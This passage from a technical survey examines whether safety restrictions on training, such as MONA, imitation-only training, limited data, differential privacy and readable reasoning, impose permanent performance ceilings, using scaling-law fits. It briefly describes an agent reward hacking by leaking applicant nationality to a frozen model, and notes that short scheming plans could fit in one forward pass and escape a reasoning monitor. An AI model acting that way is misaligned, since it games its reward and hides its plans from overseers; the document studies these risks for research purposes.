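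Some improvements to MONA bring back the problem it is meant to solve. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task and the resulting score was used as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score. Lengthening the agent's horizon also usually improves performance, but it gives the agent more room for multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which a longer horizon instead hurts performance, with looking one step ahead earning 91 and looking two steps ahead earning −91.

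### Imitation without outcome rewards

The strictest restriction is to reward no outcomes and train the model only to imitate. For AlphaGo Zero, a Go program presented in 2017, DeepMind trained one network on games by strong human players and another, of the same design, only on games against itself. The first was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of training, because winning requires good moves, whether or not a human would play them.

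Results for language models are more mixed. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Khatri and colleagues' curve to compare imitation with reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning improved faster at first, reaching about 71.5 points on a set of mathematics benchmarks while imitation was still at 69.8. But its best fitted ceiling was 74.3, and imitation of 889,000 worked solutions eventually reached 76.9. A ban on outcome rewards would therefore have appeared to lower performance in a short experiment and raise it in a long one. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either method alone.

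That result depends on the solutions having come from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The student received no outcome rewards itself but benefited from its teacher's. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy and would have to imitate people or an earlier model. If outcome rewards make a model likely to scheme, copying a teacher trained on them may also pass on some of its unwanted traits.

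The ceiling depends partly on the teacher's ability and partly on the student's starting ability. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured both, using a method in which the student writes an answer and a teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student receives no feedback on whether the answer is right. The teacher had 8 billion parameters, and the students had 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion.

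When teacher and students answered directly, the largest student reached 92 percent of the teacher's accuracy and the smallest 55 percent. When they reasoned at length first, these fell to 76 and 34 percent, partly because the smaller students often failed to stop reasoning and give an answer. Scores on the problems used to monitor training did not clearly improve after the first steps. In all 27 combinations of training method, student size and benchmark, the trained student solved fewer problems in a single attempt than it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training. Most of the gain came from problems the student could already solve sometimes. As with a drift limit, a better starting model would probably raise this ceiling more than further training.

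Students can exceed their teacher's level. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) trained students to exaggerate what distinguishes the teacher from a base model, instead of just copying the teacher. When this difference was scaled up by 25 percent, students beat teachers of the same size in every setting tested, but scaling it up by 50 percent could make training unstable and lower the scores. The teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. The students moved further in a direction set by outcome rewards, so the method may help less when no stage of training has used such rewards.

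Other evidence suggests that a ban on outcome rewards sacrifices more performance as models improve. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's developers added reinforcement learning to a model that had made about three passes through its imitation data. In every domain they evaluated, the resulting model matched or beat a version that had continued with imitation for about five passes, until it stopped improving. More imitation of the same examples could not replace the outcome rewards.

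*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on models that process both images and text. Imitation worked better for weak models, while the gains from reinforcement learning grew with model strength, probably because a weak model rarely produces a correct answer and so gets little useful reward to learn from.

A model could learn to perform better by imitation if it had more demonstrations, better demonstrators, or demonstrators with more time or help. In imitative amplification, the model itself helps the people it learns from. But if a developer has an expert who can both demonstrate and judge actions, the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues supports training on the expert's judgements, since even perfect imitation would only equal the expert.

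## Losses that data or reasoning steps recover and training compute does not

In several of these cases, something other than extra training would raise the ceiling, such as a better overseer or more demonstrations. When no amount of training compute recovers a loss, the reason is often a shortage of another resource. The loss then has no compute multiple, but a finite amount of that resource would recover it. Researchers have estimated or analysed such requirements for training text, privacy guarantees and the reasoning steps that a model writes before it answers.

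### A fixed supply of text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3 percent while pretraining compute quadruples. The paper examines how good a model could become with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text.

The developer can use the extra compute to train on the same text more times or to train a larger model. Both eventually made the models worse, because a model with too many passes or parameters starts to memorise its training text, and its loss on new text rises. Under this standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when the number of passes was tuned for each. The lowest loss was 3.75.

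The main remedy was stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step and so discourages memorisation. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes all tuned for each model size, loss fell steadily as models grew:

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the loss approaches 3.43. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by these limits instead of by their losses at one compute budget. With enough compute, the recipe with the lower limit has the lower loss, even if it is worse at small scale. The limit is an extrapolation, but by the formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of it. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds changed the estimated limits by at most 0.02.

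They then tried ensembling, which means training several models independently and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. Training each member for more passes over the data with less weight decay lowered the limit further. Each member then overfits more, but a large ensemble does better.

| Recipe | What grows without limit | Loss |
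|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (best run) | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay | Model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble | Number of models | 3.34 |
| Retuned ensemble | Number of models | 3.27 |
| Combined recipe | Number and size of models | 3.17 |

With 200 million tokens, extra training compute cannot bring the standard recipe below a loss of 3.75, but more text can. Kim and colleagues ran the recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, it needs 2.29 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.43 and 5.17 times as much to reach 3.17. The 5.17 figure relies on extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

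The ceiling at 3.75 therefore belonged to the recipe and not to the text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, explain how such a ceiling arises, using a formula from earlier work:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P (R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes over them, and the other letters besides L and N are fitted constants. The last term, a penalty for overfitting, is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and model size. Training compute is 6UNR, so when U is fixed, extra compute must increase N or R, and the penalty eventually outgrows the benefit.

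On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP, and its loss rose with more compute. Baron and colleagues adjusted the training settings to the scale of each run and added ensembling, which lowered the loss to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and below 3.20 at 10^20. Without ensembling, the better settings only delayed the rise in loss.

Other changes have moved the limit again. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens. Reducing the batch size (the amount of text used for each update) from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Regrouping the documents on every pass and changing how the model stores its vocabulary lowered it further to 2.946, and the model could then benefit from 32 passes over the data instead of 8.

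But small batches require many more updates, which must run one after another. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens of text could take more than 20 years to get close to its best loss. At that point the main limit is time, and extra chips can only partly make up for it.

Developers can also get more out of the same text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) trained models on an extra copy of each passage with random words hidden, and estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, 2026) had another model rewrite each document up to 32 times. This was worth 1.48 times as much text, or 1.80 times when it instead inserted explanations between parts of the document. That model had trained on far more than their 200 million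 tokens, so some of the gain may have come from its training text, though they expect the benefit to hold without outside help.

When text is scarce, a safety filter that also removes harmless text raises the loss by leaving less data to train on. According to the 2025 fits, the part of the loss above about 1.9 is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −0.23 or −0.24. If a filter removed 9 percent of the 200 million tokens, and the removed text was typical of the whole, the loss limit of the combined recipe would rise from 3.17 to about 3.20. More compute would not undo this increase, but replacing the lost text with other typical text would.

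### Privacy guarantees

A restriction can also protect the people whose data a model learns from. Differential privacy guarantees that no single person's data has much effect on the trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. For every set O of possible trained models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in O] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With a budget of 1, including a person's data makes any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. A smaller budget gives stronger protection.

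Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping the size of the correction that each training example can make and adding random noise to each batch's average correction. Extra compute helps at first because it allows larger batches, in which the noise is smaller relative to what the model learns. But larger batches also use each person's data more often, which requires more noise to keep the same guarantee, so the benefit eventually fades.

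In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured where this happens. They trained models with up to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, varied the noise, and estimated the best loss for many combinations of compute, privacy budget and number of people. They found a critical compute budget, beyond which more compute brings little or no improvement. For 100 million people and a privacy budget of 1, the main text gives a critical budget of about 10^20 FLOP, while the appendix gives 5.2 × 10^21. The estimates may differ because the curve flattens gradually. The table uses the appendix's estimates.

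| People | Privacy budget | Compute at which gains end (FLOP) | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 2.81 |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10^22 | 1.36 |

With 10 million people and a privacy budget of 1, the loss stays at about 3.73 however much compute the developer adds. Data from ten times as many people would lower it to 2.26. A 16-fold increase in the privacy budget would lower it by about as much, but would give up some of the privacy protection. These figures come partly from interpolation and extrapolation, and the budget increase needed to match ten times as many people may be different for today's much larger models.

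Google used an updated version of these scaling laws to plan a one-billion-parameter language model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest openly released model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its training settings imply that training used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The privacy budget is at most 2, but the guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person, so someone whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection.

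| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers say VaultGemma is roughly as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. But they found no sign that it had memorised its training text, while every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

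The guarantee should cause a gap like the one on TriviaQA, because a fact that appears in only one sequence can have little effect on the model, however long it trains. More sequences stating the same fact would help. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of the models' writing that is factually correct. On AI topics, the average was 43 percent for VaultGemma, 52 percent for Gemma 3 and 28 percent for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma and GPT-2 both averaged about 39 percent. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe.

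### Problems that need one step after another

A restriction on reasoning can make a third resource scarce, the number of steps a model can carry out one after another. Most language models are Transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers in sequence. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. A wider model does more work in parallel, but the number of sequential steps it can carry out before producing a token depends on the number of layers.

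This matters for problems in which each step depends on the last. Suppose that five cards lie in the order A B C D E and a model has to follow four instructions:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| Move the first card to the end | A C D E B |
| Swap the second and fifth cards | A B D E C |
| Reverse the order | C E D B A |

A model that writes down the order after each instruction only has to apply one instruction at a time. A model that must answer immediately has to combine all four inside its layers. It can do this faster by merging instructions in pairs. The first two together mean "take the cards from positions 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2", and the last two mean "take the cards from positions 2, 4, 3, 5 and 1". Merging those two rules gives the final order. Four instructions need two rounds of merging, 1,000 need ten and a million need 20. The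 number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list of instructions needs more rounds than a model with a fixed number of layers can perform.

A cleverer method might avoid the rounds. With two cards, for example, the model could count the swaps and check whether the total is odd. Computer scientists know of no such shortcut for five cards, and most believe none exists.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, state this belief as an assumption about two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in merging by pairs, but each gate has at most two inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and the assumption is that the reverse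 is false. The proof then has two parts:

1. A fixed-depth Transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that its width grows no faster than a power of the input length and it uses limited numerical precision.
2. The card problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if it were in TC⁰, the two classes would be the same.

If the assumption holds, no such Transformer solves the card problem for lists of every length. More training cannot change this, because the proof covers every possible setting of the parameters. A model of unlimited width could avoid this limit by storing the answer to every possible list, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length.

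*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the same assumption to prove a similar limit for a model that has to follow a chain of links to its end.

### What written steps add

Written reasoning removes the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. A model that writes T tokens goes through its layers T more times. Li and colleagues prove that a model can simulate any circuit with T gates in T written steps, by writing the output of one gate at each step.

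Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how the benefit depends on the number of reasoning steps for a slightly idealised Transformer. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can solve the card problem and any other that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading of the input. If it can grow as any power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the allowed number of steps makes new problems solvable, so a cap on the length of reasoning can also limit which problems a model can solve.

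Experiments agree with the theory. On a version of the card problem, Li and colleagues found that small Transformers without written steps usually scored about 20 percent, the rate for guessing one of five cards. They also trained models to predict the correct intermediate orders without letting them write these down and read them back. These models still did poorly, so the benefit of written steps doesn't come only from the extra information in the training data.

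*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied a version with half of the possible rearrangements. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth Transformer can do better than guessing on long lists without written steps. The small models in the study solved lists of every tested length when they could write out steps, and fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. Models trained without written steps could handle short lists, and deeper models could handle longer ones.

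This last result qualifies the claim that compute cannot help. A developer can use extra compute to train a model with more layers, and in principle merging by pairs needs only a fixed number of extra layers each time the list doubles in length. For lists of practical length, a finite number of extra layers or written steps may therefore be enough to recover the loss.

The size of the loss on ordinary tasks is less certain. He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of openly released models on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. But those models had learned to rely on written reasoning, and a model trained to answer at once might do better. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a more direct comparison from 2021, in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6 percent on GSM8K when trained with intermediate steps and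 5.2 percent when trained to answer without them. That comparison doesn't show how much of the loss a larger model would recover.

The proofs also assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which no one has proved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, still describes the larger classes that written reasoning reaches as "believed" to be more powerful than TC⁰. If that belief is wrong, a single pass might be enough for the card problem.

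*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* discusses proofs that don't need the assumption, in which the limit depends on how much information a model's layers can carry. A wide enough model could escape these limits, so they are weaker evidence that compute cannot help.

### Readable reasoning and hidden reasoning

These results imply that banning reasoning steps would limit a model's performance on long problems like the card problem. The proposal to keep reasoning in readable text would ban only hidden reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal numbers back through its layers without writing anything. The model could still write as many steps as it needs, so the proofs give no reason to expect the same limit.

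The main burden of such a ban is extra tokens. Suppose a model with a billion parameters follows 1,000 card instructions and writes five tokens after each. At about two operations per parameter per token, the 5,000 tokens take about 10^13 FLOP. This is inference compute, the unit Leike used for the alignment tax, and the developer uses it each time the model solves such a problem.

Hidden reasoning could be much more efficient, though. One token from VaultGemma's vocabulary of 256,000 carries at most 18 bits of information. The internal vector the model uses to generate that token has 1,152 numbers, or about 18,000 bits at 16 bits each. A model probably uses only a small part of that capacity, but the difference suggests that hidden steps could sometimes replace many written ones.

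*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows how to build models that replace written reasoning steps with hidden passes through the same layers. The construction works for a given computation, and the paper does not claim that every model can do this or that all the written tokens can be removed. It also cites proofs that hidden passes are more efficient for some parallel computations, while written reasoning with random choices is better for some kinds of approximate counting.

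Requiring the reasoning to be readable may add to the penalty. He et al. point out that their theorems hold whether or not people can understand the reasoning, so a model could use a private shorthand. If ordinary language takes ten times as many tokens as the shorthand, the developer pays ten times as much for the reasoning, but the model can still solve the same problems. The loss is more serious when the length of the reasoning is also capped. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, a model that needs five tokens for each card instruction can follow 800 instructions, while one that needs 50 can follow only 80.

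The same limit on unwritten reasoning helps somewhat against scheming. If a plan takes more consecutive steps than the model's layers allow, the model has to write some of its reasoning down, and a monitor can look for it. But a shorter plan could fit in a single forward pass and leave no trace in the text.

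## Telling a permanent ceiling from slow improvement

For a few restrictions, a proof or a short calculation shows that extra training compute cannot recover the loss. In the loan environment, for example, an agent that ignored nationality could not average more than 0.4, however long it trained. For most restrictions, the only evidence is a series of training runs that stops at some finite level of compute.

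If a restricted model does better than a proposed ceiling, the ceiling was wrong. But even if every restricted model tested so far has done worse, a larger one might still pass it, so these results cannot prove that the ceiling exists. Researchers can only compare how well a permanent ceiling and slow improvement predict the measured losses, and the two predictions can be very close.

### The slope of the slowdown

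One possible test is to plot the compute slowdown on a log-log graph. According to the formulas, the plot is a straight line if the recipes differ only in their exponents, but it bends upwards if the restricted recipe has a worse ceiling.

In the hypothetical example with a gap of 0.10, the restricted recipe has a worse ceiling, but the slope averages only about 0.24 between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and 0.39 between 10^24 and 10^26. A recipe whose ceiling is no worse, but whose exponent is about a quarter smaller than the unrestricted recipe's, would also have a slope of 0.24. The table compares the two explanations, with the slower recipe's constants set so that the losses agree at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

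| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, worse ceiling | Loss, slower approach | Multiple, worse ceiling | Multiple, slower approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.238 | 2.238 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 10^23 | 2.104 | 2.109 | 12 | 12 |
| 10^24 | 2.011 | 2.011 | 51 | 25 |
| 10^25 | 1.945 | 1.935 | 860 | 52 |
| 10^26 | 1.899 | 1.878 | 15 million | 110 |

A researcher with runs up to 10^24 FLOP would see the two explanations differ only at 10^23 FLOP, by 0.005 nats. If the worse ceiling is real, the slow-improvement curve still has an R² of 0.999, where R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit. At 10^26 FLOP, the extra-compute multiples under the two explanations differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

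Random variation between runs is somewhat smaller than 0.005 nats. *LeRoPE*, which modifies how a Transformer encodes the order of tokens, reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.001 to 0.002 nats across three random seeds at 217 million parameters. The difference at 10^23 FLOP would then be barely visible, and only to someone who already knew that the unrestricted ceiling was 1.69. Someone who had to estimate the ceiling from the six losses, three for each recipe, could fit them all to within 0.002 nats with a shared ceiling of about 1.73.

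### Different curves through the same points

Real estimates of a ceiling can vary far more than that. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) reports two fits to the losses of language models trained over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single power law plus a constant levelled off at 1.05, with an R² of 0.997. The sum of two power laws and a constant levelled off at 0.11, with an R² of 0.9999. The two estimates differ by more than nine times the gap in the example.

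Even fitting a single power law did not give a stable estimate of the ceiling. As Ferbach and colleagues loosened the upper limit on the ceiling, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.01 to 1.05 and the exponent from 0.048 to 0.074. Errors in an exponent also affect the multiples calculated from it, as in the comparison of LSTMs with Transformers.

Researchers disagree about reinforcement learning curves for much the same reason. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens. Others, including Meta in its announcement of the Muse Spark model, have reported scores that rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits both shapes to two runs that started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems.

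When fitted to the first 200 training steps, a straight line and a flattening curve both matched the average score on five benchmarks with an R² above 0.99, though on single benchmarks the R² was as low as 0.85. Training then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. In the extra steps, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with coding problems flattened.

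The fitted constants for the run with coding problems show how late the two shapes separate. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, they work out as follows:

| GPU-hours | Score, flattening curve | Score, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 46% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 46% | 58% |

The fitted data end at roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, where the forecasts differ by about one point. The straight line cannot continue forever, since it would pass 100 percent at about 1.3 million GPU-hours. The disagreement is over when the flattening starts, and Cheng and colleagues think it typically starts beyond the reach of most training budgets.

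Neither group has tested its forecasts very far. Khatri and colleagues also extrapolated by a factor of two, and tested only on problems like those in training. Cheng and colleagues tested on other subjects too, and their forecasts were less reliable on coding and planning than on mathematics.

The fitted ceilings are also sensitive to how the fit is done. For the run with coding problems, the ceiling on a coding benchmark was 48.5 percent when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent when they counted training steps. They warn that such values do not establish a long-run limit. Khatri and colleagues also got a different ceiling for their long run, 0.74 instead of 0.645, when they fitted an ordinary power law between 5,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours.

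A restricted run that flattens while the unrestricted run is still climbing is weak evidence of a permanent penalty, because changing the training problems produced the same pattern here without any restriction. Another part of the training recipe may cause even a real plateau, as with the data-limited ceiling that Kim and colleagues lowered.

### A theory of which penalties shrink

If curves alone can't distinguish a permanent ceiling from slow improvement, a theory of where the penalty comes from might help. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes one for alignment training applied to a finished model. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Young treats the list as a point in d-dimensional space and assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and each capability to another. Alignment training moves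 the model's representations in the safety direction. A capability is unaffected if its direction is at right angles to the safety direction. Otherwise, part of the movement changes the capability too.

Young defines the tax on a single task as the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The total tax τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that all the capability directions span. It runs from 0, for no conflict, to 1, for complete conflict. For a random arrangement of unrelated capabilities, it is approximately

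τ = τ₀ + m′/d

Here τ₀ comes from capabilities that are inherently related to safety, and m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident. Two random directions in d dimensions have a squared cosine of 1/d on average, so m′ accidental overlaps add up to about m′/d. A wider model has a larger d, which shrinks m′/d but does not change τ₀.

Suppose one capability is inherently related to safety, with a cosine of 0.2, and 100 others are unrelated. Then τ₀, the permanent part of the tax, is 0.04. The total tax is 0.14 at a width of 1,000, 0.05 at 10,000 and 0.041 at 100,000. Young shows that the largest safety gain available without changing any capability is √(1 − τ) of what it would be with no conflict. In this example, this fraction rises from 93 to 98 percent as the model gets wider. The permanent part of the tax reduces the possible safety gain by only about 2 percent.

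Plotting the tax on each task against model width would test the theory. A tax that keeps falling as width increases comes from accidental overlap, while one that levels off is permanent. Young expects the tax to keep falling for arithmetic and translation but to level off for persuasive writing and chemistry. Persuasion and manipulation both require modeling what the reader believes, so no amount of width would separate the two skills.

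Nobody has yet run this test directly. It assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions, and that alignment training changes the model too little to shift those directions. The 1/d rule also holds only on average. For a single unrelated task, the squared cosine varies by more than its average, so the measured tax could easily rise from one model to the next. And if the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to width, the total tax levels off even when τ₀ is zero. The test therefore needs separate measurements on many tasks.

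The paper has a shorter and a longer version, with the same formula and test. They differ in how much support they draw from earlier experiments, such as the finding that averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment training gives a good compromise. In the shorter version, Young does not count these results as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable trade-off would fit them. The longer version's conclusion describes them as retroactive explanations. The shorter version's position is sounder, because the theory came after the results.

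Even a successful test would not give a compute multiple, because Young defines the tax in terms of angles, which someone would still have to relate to loss or benchmark scores. The theory also covers only small adjustments to an existing model, so it does not apply to restrictions such as leaving a subject out of pretraining.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes a stronger claim about width with a much weaker method. Its claim is that the alignment tax is an artefact that disappears when researchers divide benchmark scores by model width. In the Pythia models, this changed the correlation between scores from −0.99 to +0.96. But benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 percent, while width keeps growing, so dividing two scores by width makes both fall together. That produces a positive correlation whether or not there is a tax.

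### Scores near 100 percent

A test that has become too easy can make a lasting penalty seem to disappear. Suppose a restriction halves the odds of a correct answer at every level of compute. When the unrestricted model scores 50 percent, the restricted one scores 33. At 90 percent the restricted score is 82, and at 99 percent it is 98. The difference shrinks from 17 points to 1, even though the restriction still halves the odds.

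A saturated test can also make a recipe look as if it has a permanent ceiling. If 5 percent of the answers in a test's key are wrong, both recipes' scores will level off near 95 percent, and curves fitted to those scores will show ceilings that come from the errors in the key.

Converting scores into compute also fails near a perfect score, because the curve is nearly flat there, as it is at chance level. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 99 percent has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the error rate falls with the square root of compute, one standard error either way covers a nearly sevenfold range of compute. Using harder questions or measuring loss avoids the problem. *LeRoPE* left an easy version of a retrieval test out of its main comparison because all its models had saturated it.

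### Multiples read beyond the last run

*LeRoPE* also shows how a multiple can depend on a part of the curve that nobody has measured. At the largest of five model sizes, the new method had a lower loss than any model trained with the standard one. To estimate how much compute the standard method would need to match that loss, the researchers extended the line through the standard method's last two points and got a multiple of 1.034.

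The researchers then tried the usual alternative, a fitted power law with a ceiling. Every assumed ceiling from 0.3 to 1.0 fitted the standard method's losses to within 0.006 nats, but the multiple at the largest size ranged from 0.98 to 1.12, depending on the ceiling. A value of 0.98 is impossible, because it would mean the standard method needed less compute to match a model that had beaten it. They attribute the problem to the range of model sizes, not the number of points. Adding the new method's losses to the fit didn't help, because its curve was almost parallel to the standard one.

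For a restriction with a worse ceiling, extending the last segment of the restricted loss curve gives a finite extra-compute multiple even where none exists. In the hypothetical example with a gap of 0.10, a developer with runs of both recipes at every power of ten up to 10^24 FLOP would get a multiple of 12 from a straight line through the last two restricted losses. The true multiple is 51. With runs up to 10^27 FLOP, the same method gives about 1,200, but by then the unrestricted model has passed the restricted recipe's ceiling, so no amount of extra compute would let the restricted recipe match it. The compute slowdown avoids this problem as long as the restricted model's loss lies between two losses on the unrestricted curve.

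### Penalties that fell as models grew

An early study showed that an alignment penalty seen in small models can be absent in larger ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models on people's judgements of which of two answers was more helpful or more harmful, and compared the models on seven benchmarks before and after this training. When the prompt contained only the question, small models did considerably worse after training, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. When the prompt also included worked examples, these two largest models did about as well as before.

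Bai and colleagues warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. They suggested that the effect arises partly because larger models forget less during further training. Some of the gain probably also came from learning what kind of answer a question calls for, since the gain disappeared when worked examples supplied the same information.

The penalty did not shrink on every task. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same kind of model, tested a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On Python programming, the prompt made small models worse and the two largest ones better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered performance slightly, with no clear dependence on model size. Young's test is designed to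 detect this pattern, but the study used a prompt instead of training and covered too few tasks to distinguish a permanent penalty from chance.

Most later work also finds that such penalties shrink as models grow, but the evidence is thin. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares versions of three model families before and after alignment training. The training widened the gap in uncertainty between models and human writers, but by less in larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the field and notes that most comparisons cover only two to five sizes within one family. It also notes that OpenAI greatly reduced the penalty in InstructGPT, an early assistant, by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the alignment stage. Changing the training method can therefore remove much of a penalty that might have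 looked permanent, without making the model larger.

There is also evidence that penalties remain in capable models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also damaged its general abilities more. The survey reports that methods for reducing this damage have so far left a slight loss. Since the experiment did not vary model size, it cannot show whether the loss would shrink in a larger model.

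### Experiments that would separate the two

The most direct experiment is to train both recipes over a wide range of compute, tune them with equal care, and check whether the restricted curve bends more than the unrestricted one. The table estimates what this would take in the hypothetical example, with one run of each recipe at every power of ten in compute. The difference is how far the middle restricted run would lie from a same-ceiling curve drawn through the first and last restricted runs. The last row covers the earlier example in which the restriction permanently adds 1 nat of loss on a withheld domain. The GPU-hours are based on Ferbach and colleagues' rule of thumb that an H100 chip does about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour.

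| Range of compute (FLOP) | Loss measured on | Difference (nats) | Total compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 to 10^24 | All text | 0.005 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 620,000 |
| 10^20 to 10^24 | All text | 0.021 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 620,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^26 | All text | 0.018 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 62 million |
| 10^19 to 10^21 | Withheld domain | 0.030 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 620 |

Adding smaller runs takes little extra compute and makes the difference between a permanent ceiling and slow improvement four times as large. But loss curves can bend at small scale for reasons unrelated to a restriction, as in the fits with two power laws. The unrestricted runs can be used to check for this, because they should show any bend that the restriction did not cause.

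Measuring the withheld domain separately gives the largest difference for about a thousandth of the compute, because the runs lie on both sides of that domain's crossover compute. The result is also less sensitive to the unknown ceiling. If researchers have to estimate a shared ceiling from the same runs, the difference on the withheld domain shrinks by only about 15 percent, compared with roughly a third for the differences on all text.

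A ceiling can be much easier to detect when the data cover a very wide range of compute. Ferbach and colleagues read loss values off a graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, covering about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A power law with no ceiling fit these points with an R² of 0.96, and one with a ceiling fit them with an R² of 0.9999. They did not report a fit with two power laws, so other explanations for the bend in the curve remain possible.

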